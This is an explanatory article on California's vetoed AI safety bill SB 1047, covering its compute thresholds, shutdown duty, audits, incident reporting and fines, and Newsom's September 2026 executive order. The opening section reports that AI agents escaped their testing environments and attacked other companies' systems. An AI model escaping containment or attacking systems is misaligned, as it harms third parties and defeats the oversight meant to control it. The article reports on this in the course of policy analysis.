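# SB 1047, the California AI safety bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, and his September 2026 executive order

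## The vetoed bill and the order that revived parts of it

On 18 September 2026 California governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to draft recommendations for stricter AI safety law. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported for the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters that some of the ideas came from a tougher bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The best known is the "kill switch", a way to shut down an AI model in an emergency. The vetoed bill would have put the developer in control of the switch, but the order left open who would control it. Kuang linked the governor's change of mind to public alarm, which had grown after AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their testing environments and attacked other companies' systems.

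State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February 2024. He meant it to guard against catastrophes that very capable AI models might cause or help people cause, such as an attack with a biological weapon. It would have made developers of the largest models write and follow safety plans, undergo yearly outside audits and keep the ability to shut their models down. Both houses of the Legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting chiefly that it singled out models by size, regardless of where people used them. Exactly a year later he signed a narrower law, Senate Bill 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

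Newsom's return to the kill switch raises questions about what SB 1047 would have required, why he vetoed it, and whether his 2026 order replaces it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 21 May 2024 | The Senate passes an early version, 32–1 |
| 28 August 2024 | The Assembly passes an amended version, 48–16 |
| 29 August 2024 | The Senate approves the amended version, 30–9 |
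| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 9 September 2026 | Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405 |
| 18 September 2026 | Newsom signs Executive Order N-9-26 |
| 18 November 2026 | Newsom releases the recommendations he had ordered |

The two September 2026 laws deal with outside checks on AI. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs), state-approved bodies that assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026).

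### Frontier models and training computation

All of these measures concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Such a model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start with random values. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and produces a probability for every token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. An algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, then train the model further on chosen examples and on tasks with scored results, so that it follows instructions or writes working code. Developers can also adapt a finished model to a new purpose by training it further in the same way.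 This is called fine-tuning, and it usually costs far less than the original training.

Training computation is a count of the arithmetic in this process. The unit is one operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters used for each token and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four more to work out the correction. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 operations. Both SB 1047 and SB 53 set their threshold at that number, although SB 1047 added a cost test. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 8,000 years to perform that many operations, while a data center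 with 30,000 such chips would need a little over three months.

Legislators want to regulate dangerous capabilities, but nobody can measure these reliably before a model exists. Computation is easier to regulate because developers have to reserve chips before a training run, so they know roughly how much computation it will use, and an inspector can compare that figure with hardware records. Computation is also linked to capability. Since about 2020, researchers have found that, over a wide range of sizes, a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers add computation through more parameters and more data. A high threshold also exempts university groups and small companies, which cannot afford training runs of this size.

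Training computation is still only a loose proxy for how dangerous a model is. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same level of ability with less computation, so a fixed threshold will come to miss models as capable as those it once covered. A smaller model may also be dangerous in a narrow field such as biology. In addition, some recent gains in ability come from letting a finished model compute for longer on each answer, which training computation does not include. Newsom objected to SB 1047 partly on these grounds, yet the law he signed a year later kept the 10^26 threshold.

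### Bills, vetoes and overrides

New legal duties for private companies in California ordinarily come from a statute. Under the California Assembly's *Constitution of the State of California, Article IV* (2017), the Legislature "may make no law except by statute", and it can produce a statute only by passing a bill. (Voters can also make law through ballot initiatives.) A bill needs a majority of all the members of each house, which means 41 of 80 votes in the Assembly and 21 of 40 in the Senate. The governor may then sign or veto it. If the governor does neither, the bill becomes law once a deadline passes. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 one day before the deadline, which was 30 September for bills that the Legislature passed at the end of August 2024.

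When the governor vetoes a bill, he returns it with written objections to the house where it started, and it becomes law without his consent if two-thirds of the members of each house then vote for it. Overriding the veto of SB 1047 would have taken 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The Senate had approved the final version with 30 votes, which was enough, but the Assembly had passed it with 48, six too few. Another 16 of the Assembly's 80 seats had recorded no vote and could in principle have supplied the difference. Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files* (2025) explains that lawmakers can choose whether to hold an override vote. The two-year session ended on 30 November 2024 with the veto still standing.

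### What a governor can do by executive order

Newsom's September 2026 order went through none of these steps. An executive order needs only the governor's signature, with no hearing or vote, and its legal reach is correspondingly limited. California's Attorney General described that reach in 1980 and repeated the description in *Opinion No. 92-804* (1992). According to that description, an executive order is a formal written directive that "directs and guides subordinate officers in the enforcement of a particular law". The governor's power to issue one comes from the constitutional duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and from a statute that places executive officers under the governor's supervision. A governor may also use an order to carry out duties and public policy already in the constitution and laws. But the governor "may not invade the province of the Legislature",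 and so cannot use an order to amend an existing statute or qualify how it operates.

The 1992 opinion was about a much narrower question, whether an insurance task force had to meet in public, and an Attorney General's opinion does not bind the courts. But its account of executive orders has firmer support in Article III of the state constitution, which forbids people who exercise one branch's powers from exercising another's except where the constitution permits it, and in *Lukens v. Nye*, a 1909 California Supreme Court decision.

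A governor can tell agencies to speed up tasks that a statute has already given them, or to work on how the law should change. Newsom did both in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He addressed every numbered instruction to the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), not to AI companies, and told GovOps to consult the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) on the recommendations. If he had ordered every frontier developer to build a kill switch or pay a $1 million fine, state agencies would have had no law to enforce, because neither the duty nor the fine exists in any California statute. A developer could also have asked a court to strike out that requirement.

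Executive orders can still affect companies indirectly, because the state is a large customer and a governor can tell agencies what to look for when they buy. In March 2026 Newsom ordered his administration to ensure that its procurement and use of AI protect civil rights and privacy. Such an order matters to companies that want to sell to the state, but it puts no general duty on developers that sell elsewhere.

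The one large exception to these limits is a state of emergency, when the California Emergency Services Act gives the governor much wider powers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Newsom used those powers to change how counties would run the November 2020 election. Two Assembly members, James Gallagher and Kevin Kiley, sued. The trial judge sided with them and barred Newsom from using the Act to make or change statutory law. The California Court of Appeal overturned that part of the ruling in *Newsom v. Superior Court of Sutter County* (2021). It held that the Act allows a governor to issue "quasi-legislative" orders in an emergency, meaning orders that do some of what legislation does, and that the Legislature had not unconstitutionally handed over its power by passing the Act. Newsom declared no emergency in Order N-9-26 and did not invoke the Act, so the ordinary limits apply to that order.

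### Special sessions and the route back to a statute

The recommendations due in November 2026 can therefore bind AI developers only if the Legislature turns them into bills and passes them. Newsom would like it to do so in a special session on AI, an idea he floated the day before he signed the order. Kuang noted that his 16 November deadline for the agencies would let their recommendations form the basis of such a session. A governor can summon lawmakers by proclamation on "extraordinary occasions", and they may then legislate only on the subjects the proclamation names, apart from incidental matters such as expenses. The governor can add subjects after the session has opened, according to the California Assembly's *The Executive Branch* (2016), a chapter of its handbook on state government.

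In *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, Wolffe (2026) reported on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills from the recommendations. Newsom planned a further executive order for the following week, so that agencies could start their administrative work before any of the bills passed. But he has little time left, because a new Legislature takes its seats on 7 December and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra succeeds him in January. If anyone calls a special session, it will more likely be Becerra, who has called Newsom's recommendations a starting point and promised to put "real shutdown authority into the law".

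Wolffe also reported that a special session would allow the legislation to take effect immediately. Under the constitution, however, a statute passed in a special session takes effect on the 91st day after the session adjourns, except for certain bills. The exception that could fit AI safety is the urgency statute, which lawmakers may use when the public peace, health or safety needs immediate protection. An urgency statute takes effect as soon as it becomes law, and the Legislature can pass one in a regular session too. It requires a two-thirds vote in each house, the same margin as a veto override. It also may not create an office or change an office's duties, which could matter if lawmakers want to give a state official new powers over AI companies.

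Even without an urgency clause, a special session would save time. In a regular session, a committee normally cannot hear a bill until the 31st day after its introduction, and waiving the wait takes a three-fourths vote. Special sessions are exempt from this rule. They would save even more time after the bill passes. A regular-session statute generally takes effect on the first 1 January after a 90-day wait, so an AI safety bill that Becerra signed in March 2027 would not apply until 1 January 2028. If the Legislature passed the same bill in a special session that closed on 31 March, it would apply from 30 June 2027.

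## What SB 1047 would have required

In September 2024, Newsom received the "enrolled" version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the final text that both houses of the California Legislature had passed. Most of its rules would have applied to developers of covered models, the very large models the Legislature wanted to regulate. A developer's duties would have begun before it trained such a model, and it would have had to keep some records until five years after it withdrew the model from use.

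### Which models the bill covered

SB 1047 would have counted a newly trained model as a covered model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million. The developer would have calculated the cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, regardless of what it actually spent on its own chips.

The price of computing therefore determined which test was harder to meet. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $1.44 an hour, that comes to $100 million, so a model would meet both tests at the same point. At $3 an hour, every model above 10^26 operations would cost enough to qualify. At $1 an hour, a developer could exceed 10^26 operations by more than 40 percent before the rules applied.

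A company that fine-tuned an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would also have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties for it. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have had no obligations as a developer, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*.

SB 1047 would have let GovOps change the two computation thresholds from 2027. GovOps would have had to issue new figures by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, taking into account federal thresholds and the computation used to train any models that had proved dangerous. The original figures would have stayed in force until it acted. GovOps could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected 10^26 operations to cost well under $100 million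 by 2027. If so, GovOps could have exempted more models by raising the computation threshold, but lowering it would have covered hardly any new ones.

Many of the duties extended to "covered model derivatives". These included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies changed without fine-tuning, for instance by removing a safeguard. The clause on fine-tuned copies seems to contain a drafting mistake. It applied only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it left out a copy that a hobbyist had fine-tuned for $1,000, and that much fine-tuning was too little to make the copy a new covered model. The drafters probably meant to include such copies, since the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version.

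A developer's revenue and location would not have affected whether the bill applied. Its definition of a developer included individuals, companies and nonprofits, but not government bodies. A developer working under a federal contract would have been exempt from any requirement that strictly conflicted with the contract, but only for that work.

### Critical harm

The developer's task was to prevent critical harm, which the Legislature defined as any of four things caused or "materially enabled" by a covered model or a derivative:

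- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acted with little human oversight, if a human who did the same would have committed a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
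- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The third item was aimed at AI agents. If an agent had broken into banks without anyone directing it and stolen $600 million, nobody would have needed to show that a person planned the theft. The fourth item could have applied to disasters that legislators had not foreseen, but it would have left developers less certain about what the bill covered. Legislators also gave no figure for "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide how many deaths or injuries were enough.

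Three exclusions narrowed the definition of critical harm. The first excluded harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without a covered model. If a terrorist used a model to look up a recipe that was already easy to find online, the resulting attack would not count. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains why the word "ordinary" mattered. If a model used obscure virology papers to work out how to make a bioweapon, the resulting harm could still count, even though every paper was public, because only a specialist could have done the same work unaided.

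The second exclusion covered harms involving larger software systems if the covered model had not materially contributed to the harm. The third covered harms that did not result from something the developer had done, such as creating, storing, using or releasing the model. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often have asked whether the attacker could have caused the same harm without the developer's help.

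### What "reasonable care" means

Several of the bill's duties called for "reasonable care", a standard courts have long applied in negligence cases. Under California's model jury instruction, reprinted in Nakase Wade's *401. Basic Standard of Care*, jurors compare a person's conduct with what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. Someone can fall short by doing too much or too little. Courts seldom make the test more exact because circumstances differ so much. Justia's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* quotes a ruling that ordinary care in one case might be negligence in another.

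A developer could have taken reasonable care without proving that its model was safe. If it ran the tests a careful company would run, found nothing alarming and added sensible safeguards, it could have met the standard even if someone later misused the model in a way nobody had foreseen. It would probably have failed if it skipped a cheap test that would have revealed a serious danger.

The bill listed four factors for a court to consider: the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how that protocol compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. No single factor was decisive. The comparison with competitors could have raised standards if one company adopted better practices, but it would have shown little if every company's protocol was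 weak.

Companies already had a general duty of care. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care", as an analysis by the state Senate Judiciary Committee notes. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argued from this that SB 1047 mostly clarified existing duties. That is fair for the standard of care, but the bill also added substantial requirements. In an ordinary negligence case, a victim sues after an injury and the court reconstructs what the company did. SB 1047 would have required developers to write down their precautions before training and publish a version of them, and it would have let the state go to court before anyone was hurt.

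### Before training

Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, with security suited to the risks. This included defenses against "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded attackers such as state-backed hackers. Adding security after a theft would be too late, because a thief who copies a model's parameters can run it on other machines and remove its safeguards.

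The developer would also have had to write and implement a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out protections that would amount to reasonable care if carried out, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. It also had to explain how the developer would test the model and its derivatives for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and how those tests allowed for changes people might make to the model after training.

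In the protocol, the developer would have had to explain how its tests addressed the possibility that someone could use the model to create another covered model, or to modify an existing one, in a way that might lead to critical harm. This is close to what researchers call recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design more capable successors with little or no human input.

The developer would have had to name senior staff responsible for making sure that employees and contractors followed the protocol. It would also have had to publish the protocol, with redactions allowed to protect public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information, and send the redacted version to the Attorney General, who could have requested the unredacted one. If the developer made a material change, it would have had 30 days to publish the updated protocol.

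The bill did not require an official to approve the protocol before training began. It also did not prescribe particular tests or security measures, so developers would have had wide freedom to design their own. A developer that wrote a weak protocol would have risked a court later finding that it had not met its duty of care.

### The shutdown duty

Before training, the developer would also have had to build "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model, the operation of any covered model the developer controlled, and the operation of every derivative it controlled. For a company that runs a model only on its own servers, this would have included the public chatbot, the service that supplies the model to other businesses, and the copies its own staff use.

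The words "controlled by a developer" would have exempted copies on other people's machines, including stolen ones. A developer cannot switch off downloaded copies of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, so a law requiring it to do so would in effect have banned the release of such models. In *All Eyes on Sacramento*, Kohler (2024) traced the limit to concerns in the open-source community. Mowshowitz supported the bill but warned that the exemption did nothing about the underlying danger, because nobody could shut down an open-weight model if that became necessary.

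The Legislature did not define "controlled", which would have left some cases for the courts. For example, a developer might license its model to a cloud company to run in the cloud company's data centers, but keep the right to end the license. A judge would have had to decide, based on the contract and the technical arrangements, whether the developer controlled those copies.

Shutting down a widely used model could itself do damage, for instance if hospitals or electricity companies depended on it. The bill would therefore have required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The developer could have planned an orderly shutdown, perhaps warning the most exposed customers. The bill would not have forbidden a shutdown that caused disruption.

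Only the developer would have controlled the shutdown of its model. Its protocol would have had to describe in detail the conditions under which it would shut the model down, but the bill set no conditions itself and included no general requirement to shut a model down in an emergency. The obligation would have come from two other rules. A developer would have had to follow its protocol as written, so it would have broken the law if it failed to stop the model in circumstances where it had promised to. It also could not have kept using the model, or offering it to the public, if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable.

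SB 1047 would not have let any state official order a developer to shut down a model. GovOps could have issued regulations and guidance, and the Attorney General could have asked for documents. The governor would have had no role in shutdowns. If a developer refused to act, the Attorney General would have had to sue and persuade a judge to issue an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. Judges can issue temporary orders within a day or two in urgent cases, though a fast-moving incident might be over by then.

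Judges could probably have ordered a full shutdown, even though the enrolled text did not list one among the remedies. A July 2024 draft did list it, along with deletion of the model, according to a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). Legislators removed those words in August, as Calvin noted, but they kept injunctions and added "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". Another law firm, Pillsbury (2024), wrote that a developer in violation might have to suspend its model until it complied. Suspension would also have required a court order, because the enrolled text did not make it automatic.

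### Before use or release

After training a model, a developer would have faced further duties before releasing it or using it for anything other than training, reasonable evaluation or compliance with the law. These duties covered purely internal use, so a company that wanted to use a new model to write its own software would have had to assess the model first, even if it had no plans to sell it.

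The bill would have required the developer to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and to record its tests and their results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the procedure. The developer would then have had to take reasonable care to put suitable safeguards in place, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or monitoring for suspicious use. It would also have had to take reasonable care to make the model's actions traceable to the model, as far as reasonably possible, so that investigators could tell which system had caused the damage.

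The bill would have barred a developer from using a model outside testing, or making it available, if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Unlike the duty to add safeguards, this ban did not mention reasonable care, so a developer that tested carefully but missed a serious danger might still have violated it. A court might have read the ban more leniently, since a risk that no careful company could have found is hard to call unreasonable.

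A developer would have had 30 days from a model's first use or release to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance. The developer would not have needed to file a separate statement for a derivative if it had already filed one for the original model.

### Yearly checks and incident reports

The bill would have required the developer to review its protocol each year in light of the model's current abilities and industry practice, and to reconsider its other safeguards. For as long as the model stayed in commercial or public use, the developer would also have had to file a new statement of compliance each year, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement would have assessed the critical harms the model might cause and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them even if everyone followed it. It would also have described how the signing officer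 had checked that the company was complying, including which documents he or she had read.

The bill would also have required the developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2026. The auditor would have had access to the unredacted documents and reported on the developer's compliance, any violations and the quality of its internal controls, but would not have had to run new tests on the model. The developer would then have published a redacted version of the report, and the Attorney General could have requested the full one.

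A developer had 72 hours to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General. The clock started when the developer learned of the incident or had enough facts to reasonably believe that one had occurred. An event qualified only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, and only if it happened in one of four ways:

- the model acted autonomously, other than at a user's request;
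- someone stole, leaked, misused or gained unauthorized access to the model's parameters, or the parameters escaped;
- a technical or administrative control failed critically;
- someone used the model without authorization to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

Developers would therefore have had to report some near misses. If a company found that an outsider had copied a dangerous model's parameters, it would have had to report the theft without waiting to see whether the thief used them. An agent's odd but harmless action, such as deleting a test file, would not have required a report.

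### Companies that rent out computing power

Many developers train their models on chips that belong to cloud companies. SB 1047 would have placed separate duties on anyone operating a large computing cluster, defined as machines with fast connections and a combined theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that capacity would take roughly 100,000 chips that each peak at a quadrillion operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

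When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the cluster's operator would have had to identify the customer, record how it was paying and what it wanted the cluster for, and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would have had to check this information again before each later use on that scale. Banks follow similar "know your customer" rules to detect money laundering. The operator would also have had to log the internet addresses the customer connected from, and keep records of its own compliance for seven years in case the Attorney General asked for them.

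The operator would also have needed to be able to promptly shut down any of its computing resources that the customer was using to train or run models. This requirement would have covered some models that the developer's shutdown duty did not. If a customer downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on a very large rented cluster, the original developer would have had no duty to be able to stop it, but the cluster's operator would. Neither duty would have covered a copy running on a few privately owned machines.

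### Protection for whistleblowers

SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from stopping employees from going to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punishing them for it, if the employees had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the bill's safety rules. It would also have protected employees who reported a model they reasonably believed posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law and the model was too small to be a covered model.

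The bill's definition of "employee" included corporate officers, as well as contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers involved in managing the risk of critical harm. Employees could have asked a court for a quick order against retaliation. The Attorney General or Labor Commissioner could have published a complaint, with confidential or dangerous details removed, if this served the public interest.

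Developers would also have had to set up an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. The bill required them to give the person who raised a concern monthly updates on the investigation, and to share the reports every quarter with officers and directors not implicated in them. This would have made it harder for a manager to suppress a warning or for a board to claim it had not known about one.

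### State bodies and starting dates

SB 1047 would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside the Government Operations Agency. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety, and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each have appointed two. The bill barred members from having a financial interest in a company the board regulated, which might have made the industry seat hard to fill.

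The board's main power would have been to approve or block what GovOps wrote, including the yearly update of the computation thresholds, binding rules for auditors, and guidance on preventing critical harm. The bill required developers to consider the guidance but did not require them to follow it. Neither GovOps nor the board would have licensed models or inspected companies, and the Attorney General would have enforced the law.

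The other new project was CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for researchers and others who could not afford large amounts of computing power. The bill would only have set up a 14-member consortium to design the cluster, preferably within the University of California, and to estimate its cost. Even that work depended on money in a later state budget. Wiener's office nevertheless wrote in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* that the bill would "establish" the cluster.

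The duties would have started in stages. The bill had no urgency clause, so it would have taken effect on 1 January 2025 if Newsom had signed it.

| Date | What would have begun |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | Developers' duties before training and before use or release; compliance statements and incident reports; rules for computing clusters; whistleblower protection |
| 1 January 2026 | Yearly audits; percentage fines on developers; the nine-member board; inflation adjustments |
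| 1 January 2027 | Deadline for GovOps to issue its first computation thresholds, auditing rules and guidance |

Auditors would have had to start a year before GovOps's deadline for writing the auditing rules. Until GovOps issued those rules, auditors would have relied on general best practice.

### Fines and court orders

Only the Attorney General could sue under the safety rules, and only a court could impose a fine. For a first violation, a developer could be fined up to 10 percent of the cost of the computation used to train the model, again at average cloud prices. The maximum for each later violation was 30 percent of that cost.

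| Cost of training computation | Maximum fine, first violation | Maximum fine, each later violation |
|---|---|---|
| $110 million | $11 million | $33 million |
| $150 million | $15 million | $45 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million |

The developer of the $150 million model could therefore have faced up to $105 million in fines for three violations. The bill did not cap total fines or specify whether a violation involving a second model would count as a first or a later violation.

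These fines would have applied only to violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The enrolled text did not require the harm to be a critical harm, so a violation that led to one injury could have been enough. Mowshowitz's summary instead described the fines as a penalty for causing critical harms.

Suppose the developer of the $150 million model ignored its own protocol and released the model without testing whether it could help people make biological weapons. If nobody was hurt and there was no imminent danger, a court could not have fined the company. If the Attorney General showed that the release posed an imminent threat to the public, the court could have fined the company up to $15 million. The same maximum would have applied if someone used the model to poison people and the Attorney General proved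 that the company's violation had caused their injuries.

Many violations of the paperwork rules would therefore have carried no fine, because failing to publish a protocol or hire an auditor would usually have caused no direct injury. But the Attorney General could still have sued, and a court could have issued an injunction for any violation. The fines also required less than a critical harm, so Brookings was wrong to write that the state could go to court only once a critical harm was imminent or had happened. Calvin described the bar for an injunction as high but reachable, because under California law the wrongful act must threaten irreparable injury. A missing audit report might not have met that test, but the release of a dangerous model probably would have.

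Cluster operators could have been fined even if they caused no harm, up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. Auditors who broke the rules intentionally or recklessly could also have been fined, under the same $10 million limit. The penalty clause for auditors cited the wrong paragraph, which covered the developer's duty to publish the audit report instead of the ban on lying in it. This might not have mattered much, since an auditor who knowingly lied would also have broken the rules intentionally. The bill applied the existing penalty in the state's Labor Code to retaliation against whistleblowers.

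After a disaster, damages could have cost a developer much more than fines. For the $150 million model, the maximum first fine would have been 3 percent of the $500 million in damage that could count as a critical harm. The Attorney General could also have sought compensation for the harm and, in the worst cases, punitive damages. The bill did not cap either amount. Victims would have kept any existing right to sue for negligence. A developer could not have used contracts to shift its liability under the bill to customers. If it had set up a network of companies to avoid paying, a court could have made those companies pay too.

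## How the bill was narrowed and who took which side

SB 1047 changed a good deal between February 2024, when Wiener introduced it, and the end of August, when it reached Newsom. The two largest rewrites came in June, before an Assembly committee hearing, and in mid-August, two weeks before the final votes. Several of the best-known attacks on the bill date from early August, so some of the rules they describe were no longer in the final text.

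| Feature | Earlier text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Newly trained models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance (March) | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million |
| Fine-tuning that made someone else responsible | More than 25 percent of the original training computation (early June) | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
| State oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | GovOps, a nine-member board and the Attorney General |
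| Compliance filings | Certified under penalty of perjury | No perjury clause |
| Standard for safety plans | "Reasonable assurance" (June) | "Reasonable care" |
| Fines before any harm | Possible | Only for an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" (March) | Every year from 2026 |

### What the amendments did

In March the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. Wiener wanted the bill to keep covering powerful models as training became more efficient. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups complained that developers could not tell which models the second test included, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) agreed that it lacked clarity. By early June Wiener had dropped that test and added the $100 million cost test. This gave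 small companies a clear exemption, but it also exempted powerful models that cost less than that to train. For example, the March text could have covered a company that spent $20 million to match a model trained with 10^26 operations, but the final text would not have.

The original developer stayed responsible for a modified model as long as the fine-tuning fell below a set threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) replaced the 25 percent rule with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, but doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much retraining. OpenAI had said that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Its GPT-4 model was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many, according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures.

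In August legislators added the $10 million minimum. At first it would have made little difference, because 3 × 10^25 operations would already have cost about $30 million, assuming 10^26 operations cost $100 million. It would have helped small developers because no agency could lower it.

The Frontier Model Division would have been a state office for AI safety. It would have reviewed developers' filings, accredited auditors, advised the Attorney General on violations and, under the June text, set the computation thresholds and charged developers fees. Legislators cut it from the bill in August after complaints about bureaucracy and moved what Calvin called its three most important tasks to GovOps. They dropped the June text's requirement that the Division describe which AI events were likely to amount to a state of emergency and what the governor could order in response. That left nobody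 in state government with a duty under the bill to plan for the use of emergency powers against a dangerous model.

The perjury clause was originally part of a self-certification process. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out dangerous capabilities. If it could, it certified this under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. The Chamber of Commerce called this a "catch-22", since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Senate committee answered that a developer that could not certify this could still train its model if it followed the safety rules. The Assembly committee removed the exemption anyway, so every developer of a covered model had to follow those rules.

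Until August, the bill still applied perjury to the yearly compliance filings. Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains startups, organized a letter in which founders claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Lovely correctly called that flatly untrue in *Lies and deception*. Perjury requires a willful false statement, so failing to anticipate misuse would not have qualified. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued more carefully in a letter to Wiener that company officers would have to swear to estimates of very uncertain risks, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, making the filings less informative. The August rewrite removed the perjury clause and left false filings to existing law.

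The same rewrite replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", so a developer had to behave as a careful company would but no longer had to vouch that its model would pose no unreasonable risk. The June text had defined reasonable assurance only as not meaning "full certainty or practical certainty". Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, called this open-ended and asked legislators to define the term with help from open-source developers, academics and businesses.

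In August, legislators also limited fines to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent danger. Under the earlier text, the Attorney General could have sought to fine a company just for filing an inadequate safety plan. After the change, the main remedy for such a violation was an injunction.

Some amendments made the bill stricter. The Assembly committee required outside audits from 2028, and the final text moved the date up to 2026. The bill had required developers to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models, which a company might have read as a duty only to try, so the committee replaced this with a plain prohibition. The August text required developers to publish their safety plans instead of only sending them to the state.

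### Federal or state law

OpenAI came out against the bill on 21 August, after the last major rewrite. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because biological and nuclear weapons are matters of national security and states would compete with federal agencies for the few people who understand the risks. It also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. It would have left subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring to the states.

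According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". That was mostly fair. OpenAI objected to state bodies overseeing protections against weapons of mass destruction, but did not claim that any of the bill's duties was unworkable. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that it was "vital" for AI companies to follow safety requirements, including outside testing before release.

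Congress had not passed a law of its own, which was a problem for the argument that California should wait for one. In Gandhi's *Setting the Record Straight*, the co-sponsor Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, pointed out that Congress could override California at any time by legislating. Gandhi also argued that companies could not avoid the bill by leaving California, since it would apply to anyone doing business there.

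The text did not state any such link to California. Andreessen Horowitz argued that this omission was a constitutional flaw, because states may not regulate conduct beyond their borders or burden interstate commerce far more than they benefit their own residents. The final bill still left enforcement to California officials. Because Newsom vetoed the bill, no court ruled on the constitutional question.

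### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models had the most to lose. Meta had trained its largest, Llama 3.1 405B, with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the threshold. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* noted, however, that the company's next generation might well exceed it. Rob Sherman, a Meta executive, wrote to Wiener that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

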